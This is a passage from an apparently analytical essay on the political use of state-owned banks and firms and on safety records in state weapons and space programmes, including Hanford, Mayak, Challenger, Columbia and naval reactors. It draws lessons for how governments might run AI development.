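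Patronage through credit can cost much more than this. State banks in Pakistan favoured companies with politically connected directors, and Asim Khwaja and Atif Mian estimated that political lending there cost 0.3 to 1.9 percent of GDP, according to Desai and Olofsgard's *Political Influence in Transition Economies* (2009).

It is harder to show that state banks hold back whole economies. In *Government Ownership of Banks* (2002), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and Shleifer collected ownership data for 92 countries. In the average country, the government owned 59 percent of the ten largest banks in 1970 and still owned 42 percent in 1995. They compared the political view with a "development" view that goes back to the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron, who thought state banks could fund useful projects in countries where people trusted each other too little for private banks to collect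 their savings.

Both views predict more state banking in poor countries, so La Porta and colleagues looked at what happened afterwards. Productivity should rise if state banks fund useful projects and be held back if they fund political ones. Countries with more state banking in 1970 later had slower growth in productivity and income. Each additional 10 percentage points of state ownership was associated with 0.23 percentage points less growth a year, which *Government Ownership of Banks, Institutions and Economic Growth* (Andrianova, Demetriades and Shortland, 2010) calls a "very sizeable effect".

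This is weaker evidence than the Italian loans. Well-meant lending by poor managers would also slow productivity, and bad government could cause both state banking and slow growth. Andrianova and colleagues added measures of civil service quality and property rights protection to the same data and found that the result was fragile. For 1995 to 2007, they found that countries with more state banking grew faster. Körner and Schnabel, in *Public Ownership of Banks and Economic Growth*, found harm only in countries where both the financial system and political institutions were weak, and no harm or even some benefit in highly developed ones. All of these studies compare whole countries, and the answer seems to depend a good deal on the period and the controls used.

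### Loans and jobs before elections

Elections provide a better test, because bad management and regional poverty are no worse in election years. Dinc measured yearly lending growth at the largest banks in 36 countries from 1994 to 2000. He then compared the gap in lending growth between state and private banks in election years with the gap in other years. This comparison removes the effect of permanent differences between the two kinds of bank and of anything that affects all banks in a country alike.

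In election years, state banks in the 19 emerging markets increased their lending relative to private banks by 5.5 percent of their assets. That is about 11 percent of their outstanding loans, or roughly half a percent of GDP per bank per election in the median country. The gap doesn't appear in the year before or after an election, and it remains after adjusting for growth, inflation, exchange rates and the government's budget balance.

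Part of the gap comes from private banks. In Dinc's main estimate, their lending slowed by about 3 percent of assets in election years, while state banks' lending rose by about 2.4 percent. The result isn't statistically significant in two of his alternative samples, one that replaces banks lost to mergers and one with equal numbers of state and private banks. Because he had only the banks' balance sheets, he couldn't see who received the money.

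In Turkey, state banks' lending to companies followed different cycles in provinces with different political affiliations, according to the Economic Research Forum's *Elections and economic cycles* (2020). Local government budgets showed no such cycle after the governing party, the AKP, came to power in the early 2000s. Bircan and Saka, in *Lending Cycles and Real Outcomes*, use records of all bank credit in Turkey to ask whether governments use state banks to punish some regions as well as to favour others. Election lending is also harder to police than election spending. Dinc notes that state banks' accounts are rarely part of the government's budget, so the limits that international lenders place on a budget don't apply to them.

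In a study of Brazilian manufacturing plants, Carvalho (2014) found that companies eligible for loans from government banks hired more people in politically attractive regions shortly before competitive elections. They also borrowed more from those banks at that time, and their employment grew more slowly in other regions. If the aim were to help poor regions, there would be no reason for the lending and hiring to follow the electoral calendar. The slower growth elsewhere suggests that politicians were moving jobs around more than creating them. Asatryan, Christofzik and Nover (2026) look beyond banks in *Doubling Down Political Budget Cycles*, a study of the part state firms play in the election cycle of public budgets.

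Dinc found no election effect in the 17 developed countries in his sample, and Alejandro Micco and colleagues found the same split between developed and developing countries in 2007. When Dinc tested measures of institutional quality, they didn't account for the difference. He suggests other reasons. Many state banks in rich countries belong to cities or regions, whose politicians care more about local elections than national ones. Most of the rich countries also belonged to the European Union, and elections to the European Parliament blur the line between election years and other years. So his result doesn't show that state banks in rich countries are free of political influence, and Sapienza's evidence of such influence comes from Italy, a rich country.

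### Jobs that a private owner would cut

The bargaining model's main prediction is that state firms will employ people they don't need. *Politicians and firms in seven central and eastern European countries* tested this on more than 6,300 manufacturers in Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia after the end of communism. State firms employed more people than privatized ones, were less productive, and received more subsidies and finance. The differences were largest in comparison with firms that had been private for more than three years. Productivity also rose more where firms lost access to easy financing.

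The study is good evidence that state firms kept too many workers, but weaker evidence about why. The model predicts surplus workers together with subsidies, but a government would have produced much the same figures if it wanted to protect families from the collapse of communist industry, or if it couldn't tell which managers were hiding spare workers.

Chinese data give more direct evidence of motive. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2016), in *State Capitalism vs. Private Enterprise*, traced loans and other transfers between companies in 211 state business groups and 76 private ones from 2004 to 2013. Private groups moved money towards companies with better prospects, measured by stock-market value relative to assets, while state groups moved it towards those with worse prospects. State groups propped up large, struggling employers in areas of high unemployment, or when many young men were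 entering the local labour market.

The transfers may reflect a humane policy, or at least a cautious one, since the Communist Party has long feared unrest among laid-off workers. They also depended on the career of the group's chairman. Chairmen who avoided large layoffs tended to be promoted to higher political office. Groups diverted the most money when their chairman was up for promotion, and stopped once the party's retirement rules made him ineligible. Reaching the age limit changes neither the local labour market nor a chairman's ability as a manager, so his own prospects are the most likely explanation. The diversion also shrank after crackdowns on corrupt officials in the group's home province, which suggests that some chairmen thought they had something to hide.

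Chen and colleagues see support for both the social and the political view in these results. The party wanted stability and promoted managers who provided it, so a chairman who saved jobs to advance his career was also doing what his superiors wanted. Outside shareholders restrained him a little, since state groups took less money from promising companies that they controlled less tightly. The most privileged groups, which had the easiest access to outside money, were the worst offenders.

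Shleifer and Vishny assumed that jobs win political support. Desai and Olofsgard argue that they do because voters see high unemployment as a sign of an incompetent government. A weak government can then improve its chances of staying in power by offering favours to companies that hire more people than they need, as long as voters don't find out. In Desai and Olofsgard's data from 26 former communist countries, politically influential companies had bloated payrolls, but the data measured influence rather than state ownership.

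### Concorde and prestige

Nobody has a good measure of prestige, so the evidence on it comes from individual cases. Shleifer and Vishny cite Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together, but its history is more complicated than they suggest.

Government aviation researchers and ministers chose the Concorde project before any airline had ordered the aircraft. Britain and France signed a treaty in November 1962 to develop it and split the cost. Harold Macmillan's government was trying to take Britain into the European Economic Community and hoped the project would win French goodwill, but President de Gaulle vetoed British membership two months after the treaty was signed. The British had also wanted a treaty with no exit clause because they feared the French would pull out. When a new Labour government tried to cancel Concorde in 1964, its lawyers warned that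 France could sue for heavy damages, and the work went on.

The first estimate of Concorde's development cost was £150 million to £170 million. By the time the plane entered service in 1976, Britain and France had spent more than £1 billion, and inflation explains only part of the increase. Airlines had taken out options on more than 70 aircraft, but Pan Am and TWA dropped theirs in 1973 and the other foreign airlines followed. Only the two state airlines, British Airways and Air France, bought Concordes, and they ended up with seven each.

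The French state owned Sud Aviation, one of Concorde's two main manufacturers, while private companies owned the other, the British Aircraft Corporation. The difference in ownership mattered little to the project, because the two governments paid for the development and decided whether it would continue.

Prestige was clearly one motive for building Concorde, though it is hard to say how much it mattered. Jobs also mattered. Workers assembled the British aircraft at Filton, just outside Bristol, and Tony Benn, the minister responsible for the project in the late 1960s, represented a Bristol constituency. Some of the enthusiasm was an honest mistake, since few people in 1962 foresaw the oil crisis or how many countries would ban supersonic flight over land. Much of the later spending looks like the soft budget constraint, because each new government inherited a half-finished aircraft and a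 treaty it couldn't easily leave. The political motive is clearest at the beginning, when ministers overrode the British Treasury's objections and committed their successors to an aircraft without customers.

In 1963 President Kennedy announced that the US government would help pay for a supersonic airliner larger and faster than Concorde, and national pride was at stake in that project too. Boeing won the contract. Congress ended the funding in 1971, before Boeing had finished a prototype. American presidents wanted the prestige as much as European ministers did, but Congress could refuse to pay, and no treaty prevented it from doing so.

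### Unfair comparisons and well-run state firms

Comparisons between state and private firms are often unfair to state firms. Governments keep firms that no investor would take, such as railways through sparsely populated areas, and have good reason to sell their best firms first. Privatized firms may do well because they were already good before the sale. State banks can also look worse because governments typically take over large banks that fail, as Dinc notes, so a state bank's bad loans may have been made by its former private owners.

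The study of the seven former communist countries adjusts for how governments chose which firms to sell, but outsiders can't easily account for everything officials knew about a firm. This is less of a problem for Sapienza and Dinc, who check whether the same bank behaves differently in another province or year. The evidence for a political motive is therefore stronger than the evidence that state firms are generally worse than private ones.

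State ownership also has some benefits that a search for political favours would miss. Panizza's *Bank Ownership and Lending Behavior* found that state banks' lending reacts less to economic shocks than private banks' lending. This could help sound companies through a recession, but it could also mean that state banks pay too little attention to the economy. In Italy, Sapienza found that private banks charged 0.63 points more in the province with the least competition than in the one with the most. State banks charged only 0.44 points more, so they took less advantage of their market power.

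State firms may also pay less in bribes. In *State Ownership and Corruption*, Billon and Gillanders (2015) used World Bank surveys of companies in 105 countries and found that each additional percent of state ownership went with $125 less in bribes a year. That can't hold literally for a typical firm, because the average firm paid only $2,746 in total. The result was strong only in Europe and Central Asia, and it disappeared when they measured bribes as a share of sales.

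Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts the lower bribes, but it has trouble explaining another of the findings. In the model, if bribes can be paid freely, political interference should be the same whoever owns the firm. Yet Billon and Gillanders found that firms with more state ownership were less likely to call corruption a serious obstacle.

Some state firms behave much like private ones. Norway's government owns about two-thirds of the oil company Equinor, formerly Statoil, and private investors have held shares since 2001. A ministry sets oil policy, a separate directorate oversees the oil fields, and Equinor has to compete with foreign companies. The government mostly acts like an ordinary shareholder, by voting at general meetings.

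Singapore's finance minister is the sole shareholder of Temasek, a holding company with large stakes in Singapore Airlines and the bank DBS. The government says it takes no part in Temasek's investment decisions. James Ang and David Ding (2006) found that investors valued Singapore's government-linked companies more highly than comparable private ones, though some of that premium may reflect a belief that the state would rescue them.

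These firms show that a state can own a large company without running it for political ends. They are weaker evidence against the political view than they first appear, because both governments came close to corporatization, which the theory predicts will reduce overstaffing. The politicians may also have had less to gain from interfering. Singapore's ruling party has won every election since 1959, so it has little need for the votes it could gain by overstaffing an airline.

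The managers of an AI company run on Equinor's model would have the same reasons to hurry as those of a commercial firm. Keeping politicians out of the company's decisions would end their demands for jobs and favours, but it wouldn't make the managers consider harm to people who aren't customers.

### Where politicians get what they want

The strongest evidence that state firms serve political goals comes from lending by state banks. Economists using several methods have found politicians in several countries using these banks for political ends, and the timing and location of the loans are hard to explain as incompetence or as help for the poor. There is also good evidence that state firms employ too many people, but outside China and Brazil it is less clear that officials wanted this for selfish reasons. The evidence on prestige consists of individual cases such as Concorde, in which other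 motives also played a part.

In the clearest cases of political use, politicians or party officials could appoint or promote the people in charge, and the cost was mostly in the accounts of a bank or a company, where voters were unlikely to notice it. Norway and Singapore limited politicians' power over appointments, and the US Congress could stop the American supersonic airliner because it controlled the budget that paid for it. With so few cases, this is only a plausible pattern, especially as general measures of institutional quality didn't explain Dinc's results. Democracy alone doesn't prevent political use of state firms, since politicians in Italy and Brazil used state banks to help them compete for votes.

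## What happened to safety in state programmes built for military advantage or prestige?

Banks and coal mines are a poor guide to how officials would treat a dangerous AI model. An Italian bank that lends too cheaply in its chairman's province wastes some money, but a government that runs a plutonium plant or a space shuttle for political ends can kill people. Closer precedents are programmes in which a government badly wanted a result, often before a rival got it, and used technology that could do great harm. In each, it matters who set the goal and whether anyone responsible for safety could stop the work.

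### The first atomic bomb

President Roosevelt backed the Manhattan Project because he feared a German atomic bomb. General Leslie Groves ran it for the Army, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the weapons. In the summer of 1942, before the laboratory opened, Edward Teller asked a group of physicists whether a bomb might get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen in the air. If each fusion gave off enough heat to start more, the reaction would spread around the world. Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* recounts that Compton called the idea "the ultimate catastrophe" and thought it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk it.

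Hans Bethe's first calculations suggested that a nuclear bomb couldn't ignite the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a fuller version in 1946, after bombs had already exploded in New Mexico and over two Japanese cities. They compared the energy that burning nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot gas would lose as radiation. Even on pessimistic assumptions, the losses were larger at every temperature. The margin was thinnest at about 100 billion degrees, where losses were still 1.6 times the gains, and no bomb then planned could heat enough air to that temperature. The three physicists still thought the problem was complicated enough to deserve more work.

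The calculation was serious safety work, and its answer was right. But it was checked by people who wanted to build the bomb, and secrecy kept anyone else from checking it. Los Alamos later got another calculation badly wrong. In 1954 its scientists expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll, to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because a form of lithium they had assumed was inert fed the reaction. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one crew member died.

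The physicists had strong reason to be careful about igniting the atmosphere, since they would have burned too. The project took much less care over fallout. Before the first test, in New Mexico in July 1945, the Army stationed soldiers nearby in case it had to evacuate the ranches. It didn't tell the ranchers about the test, and it evacuated nobody when the cloud passed over. Five days later Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, told Groves that the dust had been a potentially very serious hazard over a band almost 30 miles wide and 90 miles long. He advised against another such test without at least 150 miles of empty land in every direction. Warren had no authority to overrule Groves. In 1951 the government opened a permanent test site in Nevada, 65 miles from Las Vegas.

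The two dangers differed in the felt share of harm, the part of a harm that an office-holder expects to answer for, politically or personally. Groves and Oppenheimer would die with their families if the air caught fire, but they would probably never hear about a rancher who fell ill years after a secret test.

### Going on without Germany

In November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos captured papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany wasn't close to having an atomic bomb. The danger that had justified the Manhattan Project was gone, but the work went on at full speed.

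Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, resigned after learning that the Germans had given up their bomb project. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. Rotblat (1985), in *Leaving the bomb project*, recalled that security officers had compiled a thick dossier accusing him of spying. According to the record of an interview with him in Digital Commonwealth, a Massachusetts online archive, US authorities nearly blocked his departure and told him not to discuss his reasons with anyone.

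Rotblat later asked colleagues why they had stayed. Most said they wanted to find out whether the bomb would work. Others hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed with him but feared for their careers. The hope of saving lives was a serious reason, because the Pacific war was still killing large numbers of people. The decision to go on therefore doesn't show that the project's leaders were reckless.

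The Manhattan Project's leaders had other goals besides beating Germany. By Joseph Rotblat's account, General Groves remarked over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union. Rotblat was recalling this forty years later, but Groves gave similar testimony under oath in 1954, saying that within about two weeks of taking charge he had regarded Russia as the enemy and run the project on that basis. Most of the scientists didn't know that the race against Germany had turned into one against the Soviet Union.

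### Plutonium at Hanford

Groves chose Hanford, on the Columbia River in Washington state, as the place to make plutonium. Workers there dissolved used reactor fuel in acid to extract the plutonium, which released radioactive iodine through tall chimneys. Iodine-131 loses half its radioactivity every eight days, so letting the fuel cool for a few months before dissolving it gets rid of nearly all the iodine-131, but during the war nobody wanted to wait. From 1944 to 1947 Hanford released nearly 685,000 curies of radioactive iodine, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994 to go through the secret files. A curie is roughly the radioactivity of a gram of radium. DuPont, the contractor that ran the plant, proposed a practice evacuation, but Groves refused because he thought it would wreck the project's secrecy.

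The Hanford plant became much safer after the war. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over in 1947, and its advisers concluded that wartime risks were no longer justified. Operators let the fuel cool longer and fitted scrubbers that removed an estimated 90 percent of the iodine from the exhaust. By 1949 daily emissions were a thousandth of their wartime peak. The plant was still making plutonium for bombs, so military purpose alone doesn't account for the earlier releases.

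The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The US Air Force wanted to know how much plutonium the Soviets were making and hoped to find out by detecting the gases from their plants. Hanford's emissions had become too low to practise on, as instruments could detect them no more than two miles away. In October the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, which had replaced DuPont, agreed to raise them for a night. On 2 and 3 December workers dissolved fuel that had cooled for only 16 days, instead of the usual 90 to 100, and left the scrubbers off. The experiment was called the Green Run because the fuel was so fresh.

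ACHRE put the iodine released at roughly 8,000 curies, and a later reanalysis put it at 11,000, give or take 3,000. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by the GAO, Congress's auditors, gives almost 28,000 curies for all the radioactive material released. The weather was unsuitable for the release, and the cloud hung over the area for several days instead of blowing away. Readings on some vegetation reached 400 times the level then thought safe for livestock over long periods. The iodine spread as far as Kettle Falls, near Canada, and Klamath Falls in Oregon, according to the National Park Service's *The Green Run*.

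Jack Healy, who worked in the plant's division responsible for radiation safety, said he made the decision to go ahead with the release that evening himself, and he remembered no pressure from the Air Force. His superior, Herbert Parker, called the risk "negligible" in his monthly report, though he added that the health staff would resist doing it again. So the safety staff had power over the release, and they used it to approve an experiment that broke their own rules. Nobody yet understood that the main danger was to children who drank milk from cows on contaminated pasture. Healy later said that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known this.

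ACHRE judged the health effects of the Green Run quite limited and found little evidence that it had been useful. The Air Force's secret histories of atomic intelligence do not mention it, and the people who lived downwind learned of it in 1986.

Officials justified such secrecy mainly on security grounds, but embarrassment was another reason for it. In 1946 two security agents took a Hanford biologist around local farms and introduced him as a Dr. Herd of the Department of Agriculture, so that he could measure the iodine in the animals' thyroids without the farmers knowing. In 1954 Parker warned that parts of the Columbia River might have to close to fishing. Managers worried about public relations and about what the Soviets could work out from the figures, and for years they did not warn the public about the fish. The Washington Post reported that Senator John Glenn, whose committee studied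 Hanford's papers, told the press that the weapons programme had put large numbers of workers at risk and "swept the problem under the carpet".

### The explosion at Mayak

The Soviet counterpart to Hanford, now called Mayak, is in the southern Urals. After Hiroshima, Stalin wanted a bomb as fast as possible and put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge. Plant doctors could move a sick worker to a job with less radiation exposure, but they couldn't halt production. According to figures Soviet officials later published, the average worker in the separation plant received more than 100 rem in 1951, over twenty times today's annual US limit. From 1949 to 1956 the plant also dumped about 2.75 million curies of liquid waste into the Techa, a small river that villagers drank from.

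Mayak stored its most dangerous waste in steel tanks that needed constant cooling because the waste generated heat. The cooling in one tank failed, and so did the instruments that should have warned the operators. The water boiled away, and on 29 September 1957 the dry salts at the bottom blew up with a force of at least 70 tonnes of TNT. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Most of it fell nearby, and the wind carried the rest some 300 kilometres. Officials moved about 1,100 people out of the nearest villages within ten days and nearly 10,000 more over the following year and a half, often without telling them why.

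No public inquiry followed. Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist in exile, mentioned the explosion in a British magazine in 1976, and the head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The CIA had known about the accident since around 1959 but kept quiet, perhaps to avoid alarming people living near American plants. The Soviet government confirmed the accident in 1989.

Dictatorship made all of this worse, because Soviet farmers couldn't sue and Soviet newspapers couldn't investigate. But in Hanford's first few years, its neighbours knew no more than Mayak's did, and both governments gave the same reason for the secrecy. The clearest difference is that Hanford began to clean up in 1947, while Mayak's managers kept dumping waste. The Americans had a bomb by then and the Soviets didn't, which may have mattered as much as the form of government.

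### Challenger

NASA launched the space shuttle on live television, so secrecy can't explain what went wrong with it. The United States built the shuttle partly for prestige and partly on the promise that it would make spaceflight cheap and routine. In July 1982 President Reagan made it the main launch vehicle for military and civil missions and told NASA to make it "fully operational and cost-effective". The more often it flew, the less each flight would cost, so NASA planned many flights. One early plan had a launch every week, and in 1985 the agency still projected 24 a year by 1990.

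NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985. It had scheduled 15 for 1986, and the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident doubted that it could have flown that many. Spare parts were so scarce that, of the roughly 300 parts technicians needed for Challenger's last flight, they took 45 from other shuttles. Crews due to fly later in 1986 would have had little more than 30 hours each in the simulator, which one astronaut called "ridiculous".

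Politicians also wanted seats on the shuttle. NASA made late changes to fit in Senator Jake Garn and Representative Bill Nelson, and each change meant new software, new plans and less time to train. Leonard Nicholson, a manager at the Johnson Space Center, said his staff had complained about late changes in general, but the political advantages outweighed their objections. A shuttle seat was a political benefit much like a job at a state steelworks, but providing it took time from people preparing a dangerous flight.

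The Challenger accident began with a failure in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights, but because those flights returned safely, managers began to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold would stiffen the seals and advised against launching below 53°F. According to *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of its Marshall Space Flight Center, company executives and Marshall's project managers rejected a delay. The officials who made the final decision never heard that the engineers were still opposed, and nobody had asked a safety specialist to join the discussion. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven crew members died.

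The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident questioned everyone who took part in the decision, under oath, about rumours that the White House had wanted the launch to go ahead in time for a presidential speech, and found no evidence of outside pressure. But the managers were under pressure to launch even without a White House request, because politicians and NASA's leaders had set the flight rate years earlier, and by 1986 the managers had made it their own goal. The House of Representatives' *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) conceded that Congress had helped to create this pressure by demanding a reliable schedule and competitive prices.

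Managers also underestimated the danger. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, found that NASA's management put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it closer to 1 in 100. Two of the programme's 135 flights ended in the loss of the shuttle, a rate close to the engineers' estimate.

### Columbia

NASA had seventeen years to learn from the Challenger accident before it lost Columbia in 2003. By 2001, the International Space Station was late and over budget, and NASA needed to convince the White House and Congress that it could keep to a plan. It promised to launch the station's Node 2 section on 19 February 2004. Sean O'Keefe, who took over NASA in late 2001, had proposed the station's recovery plan while at the White House budget office. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the launch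 date was realistic when NASA first approved it. Delays then used up the spare time, and by late summer 2002 NASA needed to launch ten flights in less than 16 months to meet the date. Headquarters sent managers a screensaver that counted down to it.

Meanwhile, pieces of insulating foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank and hitting the spacecraft. The original design rules did not allow the tank to shed any debris. Foam or other debris had caused damage on every flight, but because every damaged shuttle had landed safely, NASA had come to treat the damage as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece of foam from the mounting that joins the tank to the shuttle struck one of the boosters. Whenever NASA had noticed foam loss from that spot before, it had classified the loss as a problem that engineers had to solve or prove harmless before the next launch. This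 time managers declined to classify it that way. They asked for an explanation instead, and set a deadline that slipped until after Columbia's flight.

Columbia took off on 16 January 2003, and 82 seconds later a piece of foam from the same place hit its left wing. Engineers asked three times for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers refused. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, wrote in an email that the official reason for flying with the foam problem "was lousy then and still is". As the board reads it, she was concerned that without a better reason to fly, NASA would have to delay the next launch. Columbia broke up during re-entry on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

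The board was more careful than many accounts about whether the schedule caused the accident. It concluded that the Node 2 date "may well have subtly influenced" how managers treated the foam, but no document shows anyone choosing the schedule over the crew. *NASA Responds to the Columbia Accident Report* (Cowing, 2003) reports that Admiral Harold Gehman, who led the board, said every manager denied there had been schedule pressure and every ordinary worker reported it. The board believed the workers, and the launch charts support their account. More than half the slides in some monthly briefings to O'Keefe dealt with how many spare days remained before Node 2.

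NASA had safety staff in 2003, but they depended on the shuttle programme for money and information, which left them badly placed to challenge its managers. *NASA Propelled by Schedule Pressure, Report Says* describes how the agency was hurrying again three years after this second disaster, this time to finish the station by 2010, and had delivered a redesigned fuel tank to the launch site before completing the tests on it.

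### Rickover's reactors

The US Navy's reactor programme is the best evidence that a government can pursue military advantage with a dangerous technology and keep it safe. The Navy wanted submarines that could stay underwater for months, and wanted them before the Soviet Union had them. Hyman Rickover, an engineering officer, ran the programme from its start in 1948, and the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, went to sea in 1955. By 2003 the programme had put reactors in 210 ships and run them for a total of more than 5,400 years, according to the NASA/Navy Benchmarking Exchange (2003). The Navy says it has never had a reactor accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed anyone.

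NASA's investigators were struck by how much responsibility was concentrated in one office, Naval Reactors. It designs and tests the reactors, approves crew training and oversees maintenance until the ship is scrapped. It belongs to both the Navy and the Department of Energy. Rickover held a post in each of their predecessors, so when one side obstructed him he could act through the other. The office has no separate safety department, because every engineer is responsible for the safety of his or her own part. All the technical managers concerned have to agree to an important decision, and if nobody disagrees, managers are supposed to look for an objection. Headquarters was also small. At the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board's *Public Meeting* (2003), a Naval Reactors official described a staff of 380, about half of them engineers. A warning had less far to go in an office of that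 size than at NASA in 1986, where the engineers' warning stopped a level or two below the people who needed it.

Rickover also stayed for 34 years. A NASA administrator usually leaves after three or four, so one who cuts a safety budget is rarely still in office when an accident follows. Rickover would have had to explain any accident himself, and he took part in the first sea trials of nearly every nuclear submarine. His successors serve eight-year terms, set first by a 1982 executive order and later by law.

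A serious accident could also have ended the programme. Nuclear ships need harbours, often in large cities and sometimes in foreign countries, and a reactor leak in one harbour would have made it hard to enter the others. Rickover depended on Congress, which had protected him when admirals wanted him to retire, and he could expect little help from it after a disaster. So safety mostly served military advantage, which isn't true of every technology.

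Safety and military advantage did conflict at times. The US Navy's second nuclear submarine, the *Seawolf*, had a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which promised more power from a smaller plant. The reactor leaked, and sodium burns on contact with water. Rickover had it removed and used water-cooled designs from then on. The Soviet navy kept using liquid-metal reactors, and its Alfa-class submarines were faster than any the Americans had. In 1968 the liquid-metal reactor of an earlier Soviet submarine, K-27, failed and killed nine of the crew. Water-cooled Soviet reactors also had deadly accidents. Soviet leaders kept the accidents secret and continued the programme.

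The Soviet navy is a useful comparison because its technology and military purpose were much the same. The US Army offers a smaller comparison. It ran its own reactor programme without a leader like Rickover, and in 1961 an accident at one of its reactors in Idaho killed the three men on duty. The Army gave up on reactors in the 1970s.

There are reasons to be less impressed. A Naval Reactors official helped check the facts in NASA's study, and outsiders can't easily inspect a classified programme. A safe reactor also doesn't guarantee a safe submarine. In 1963 the *Thresher* sank with 129 men aboard. The National Interest's *How the Tragic Sinking of Two Nuclear Submarines Transformed the U.S. Navy* explains that investigators couldn't be certain of the cause, but a common theory is that a pipe burst, the reactor shut itself down as designed, and the crew couldn't restart it in time to save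 the ship. Rickover afterwards shortened the restart procedure.

The Navy responded to the loss of the *Thresher* by setting up SUBSAFE, which certifies that a submarine's hull and pipes will keep the water out. Naval Reactors puts all authority in one office, but SUBSAFE divides it. U.S. Navy slides describe a "separation of powers" in which one authority runs the programme, another sets the technical standards and a third checks safety. The Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. Since then it has lost one, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not yet certified. Both arrangements worked, so the way authority is organised can't be the whole explanation. Both programmes also gave someone who understood the machinery the power to keep a ship in port.

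### Locks on nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon is supposed to work every time the president orders it and never at any other time. Improving a weapon's design for one of these goals often weakens it for the other, and military commanders, who have to win the war, tend to worry more about a weapon that fails to work than about one that detonates when it shouldn't.

In December 1960 members of Congress toured NATO bases in Europe with Harold Agnew, a physicist from Los Alamos. At a German airfield they saw American atomic bombs loaded on German planes. The only safeguard against an unauthorised attack by the pilots was a young American sentry with a rifle. Engineers at Sandia, another weapons laboratory, were developing a lock that would keep a bomb from arming until someone entered a code, and Agnew promoted it. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks, called permissive action links,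 for the weapons assigned to NATO.

Many officers disliked the idea of putting code locks on nuclear weapons, because a lock could jam or the codes might not arrive during a war. The Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and long-range missiles, kept the locks off its own weapons until the 1970s. The Navy's missile submarines had no lock that needed a code from outside the submarine until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, claimed that the Strategic Air Command got around one safeguard on its Minuteman missiles by setting the code to eight zeros, though the Air Force has denied this.

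Protection against accidents spread even more slowly. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps towards exploding. Parker Jones, who supervised safety work at Sandia, wrote in 1969 that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a catastrophe. By the 1970s Sandia had designed weapons with parts that would fail early in a fire or crash, leaving the bomb unable to detonate. But refitting old weapons was expensive, and the armed services preferred to spend the money on new ones. In 1990, when the physicist Sidney Drell led a review for Congress, only about half of the American stockpile had the new protection.

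Officials moved faster on these safety devices when the devices also gave them power. The president first got locks on the weapons that allies might seize, where a lock strengthened American control. He got them later on weapons held by his own commanders, who would lose some independence. Protection against fire and crashes, which gave nobody more control, came last. Some of the delay was reasonable, since many of the older weapons were due to be retired anyway.

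### What the safer programmes had in common

Fear of the consequences explains much of this record, but not the decision to fly the shuttle. NASA's managers knew that the whole country would watch an accident and blame them for it. They let the shuttle fly because they didn't believe the danger was real, and the engineers who did believe it couldn't stop them. At Hanford, by contrast, Healy understood radiation as well as anyone did in 1949 and had the power to call off the Green Run, but the people at risk were strangers who wouldn't find out for decades.

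Safety seems to require both that whoever is in charge expects to face consequences for an accident and that someone who understands the technology can stop the work.

| Case | Would those in charge have paid for an accident? | Could someone who understood the danger stop the work? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igniting the atmosphere | Yes, with their lives | Yes, the physicists had Compton's support | They did the calculation before the test |
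| Fallout from the first test | Hardly | No, the doctors only advised | Fallout drifted over ranches without warning |
| Green Run | Hardly | Yes, the health staff | The staff approved the release |
| Mayak | Only if production stopped | No | Explosion and mass evacuation |
| Space shuttle | Yes | No, the warnings didn't get through | Two shuttles lost |
| Naval reactors | Yes | Yes | No reactor accident, according to the Navy |

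The evidence is weaker than the table makes it look. The table covers only six cases, and anyone who already knows how six cases ended can usually find two conditions that fit them. Accidents also lead to inquiries, and investigators who look for schedule pressure will probably find it, because nearly every large project has some. President Kennedy's deadline for landing on the Moon put NASA under at least as much pressure as Node 2 did. After three astronauts died in a fire during a ground test in 1967, NASA rebuilt the capsule and still met the deadline. Naval Reactors also had other advantages. It built similar reactors for decades with steady funding, whereas the shuttle was still close to an experiment when it stopped flying.

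Comparisons within a single programme are better evidence, for the same reason that it helped to compare one Italian bank across provinces. Hanford cut its emissions after 1947 while doing the same job for the same government. The Navy stopped losing submarines to flooding after it gave inspectors the power to hold submarines back. In New Mexico, the people testing the bomb studied the danger to themselves much more carefully than the danger to the ranchers. But other things changed at the same time, since Hanford had better filters by 1948 and the Navy had better steel. The comparisons make it likely that authority and exposure to blame affect safety, but they don't show how much.

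Most of these programmes also had plenty of warning. Engineers could see scorched seals, count the dents left by foam and measure the iodine in sheep's thyroids years before anyone outside knew of a problem. Officials who ignored these signs could have checked them. If a technology gives no visible sign of trouble before it fails, an expert who wants to stop the work would have much less evidence to show officials.

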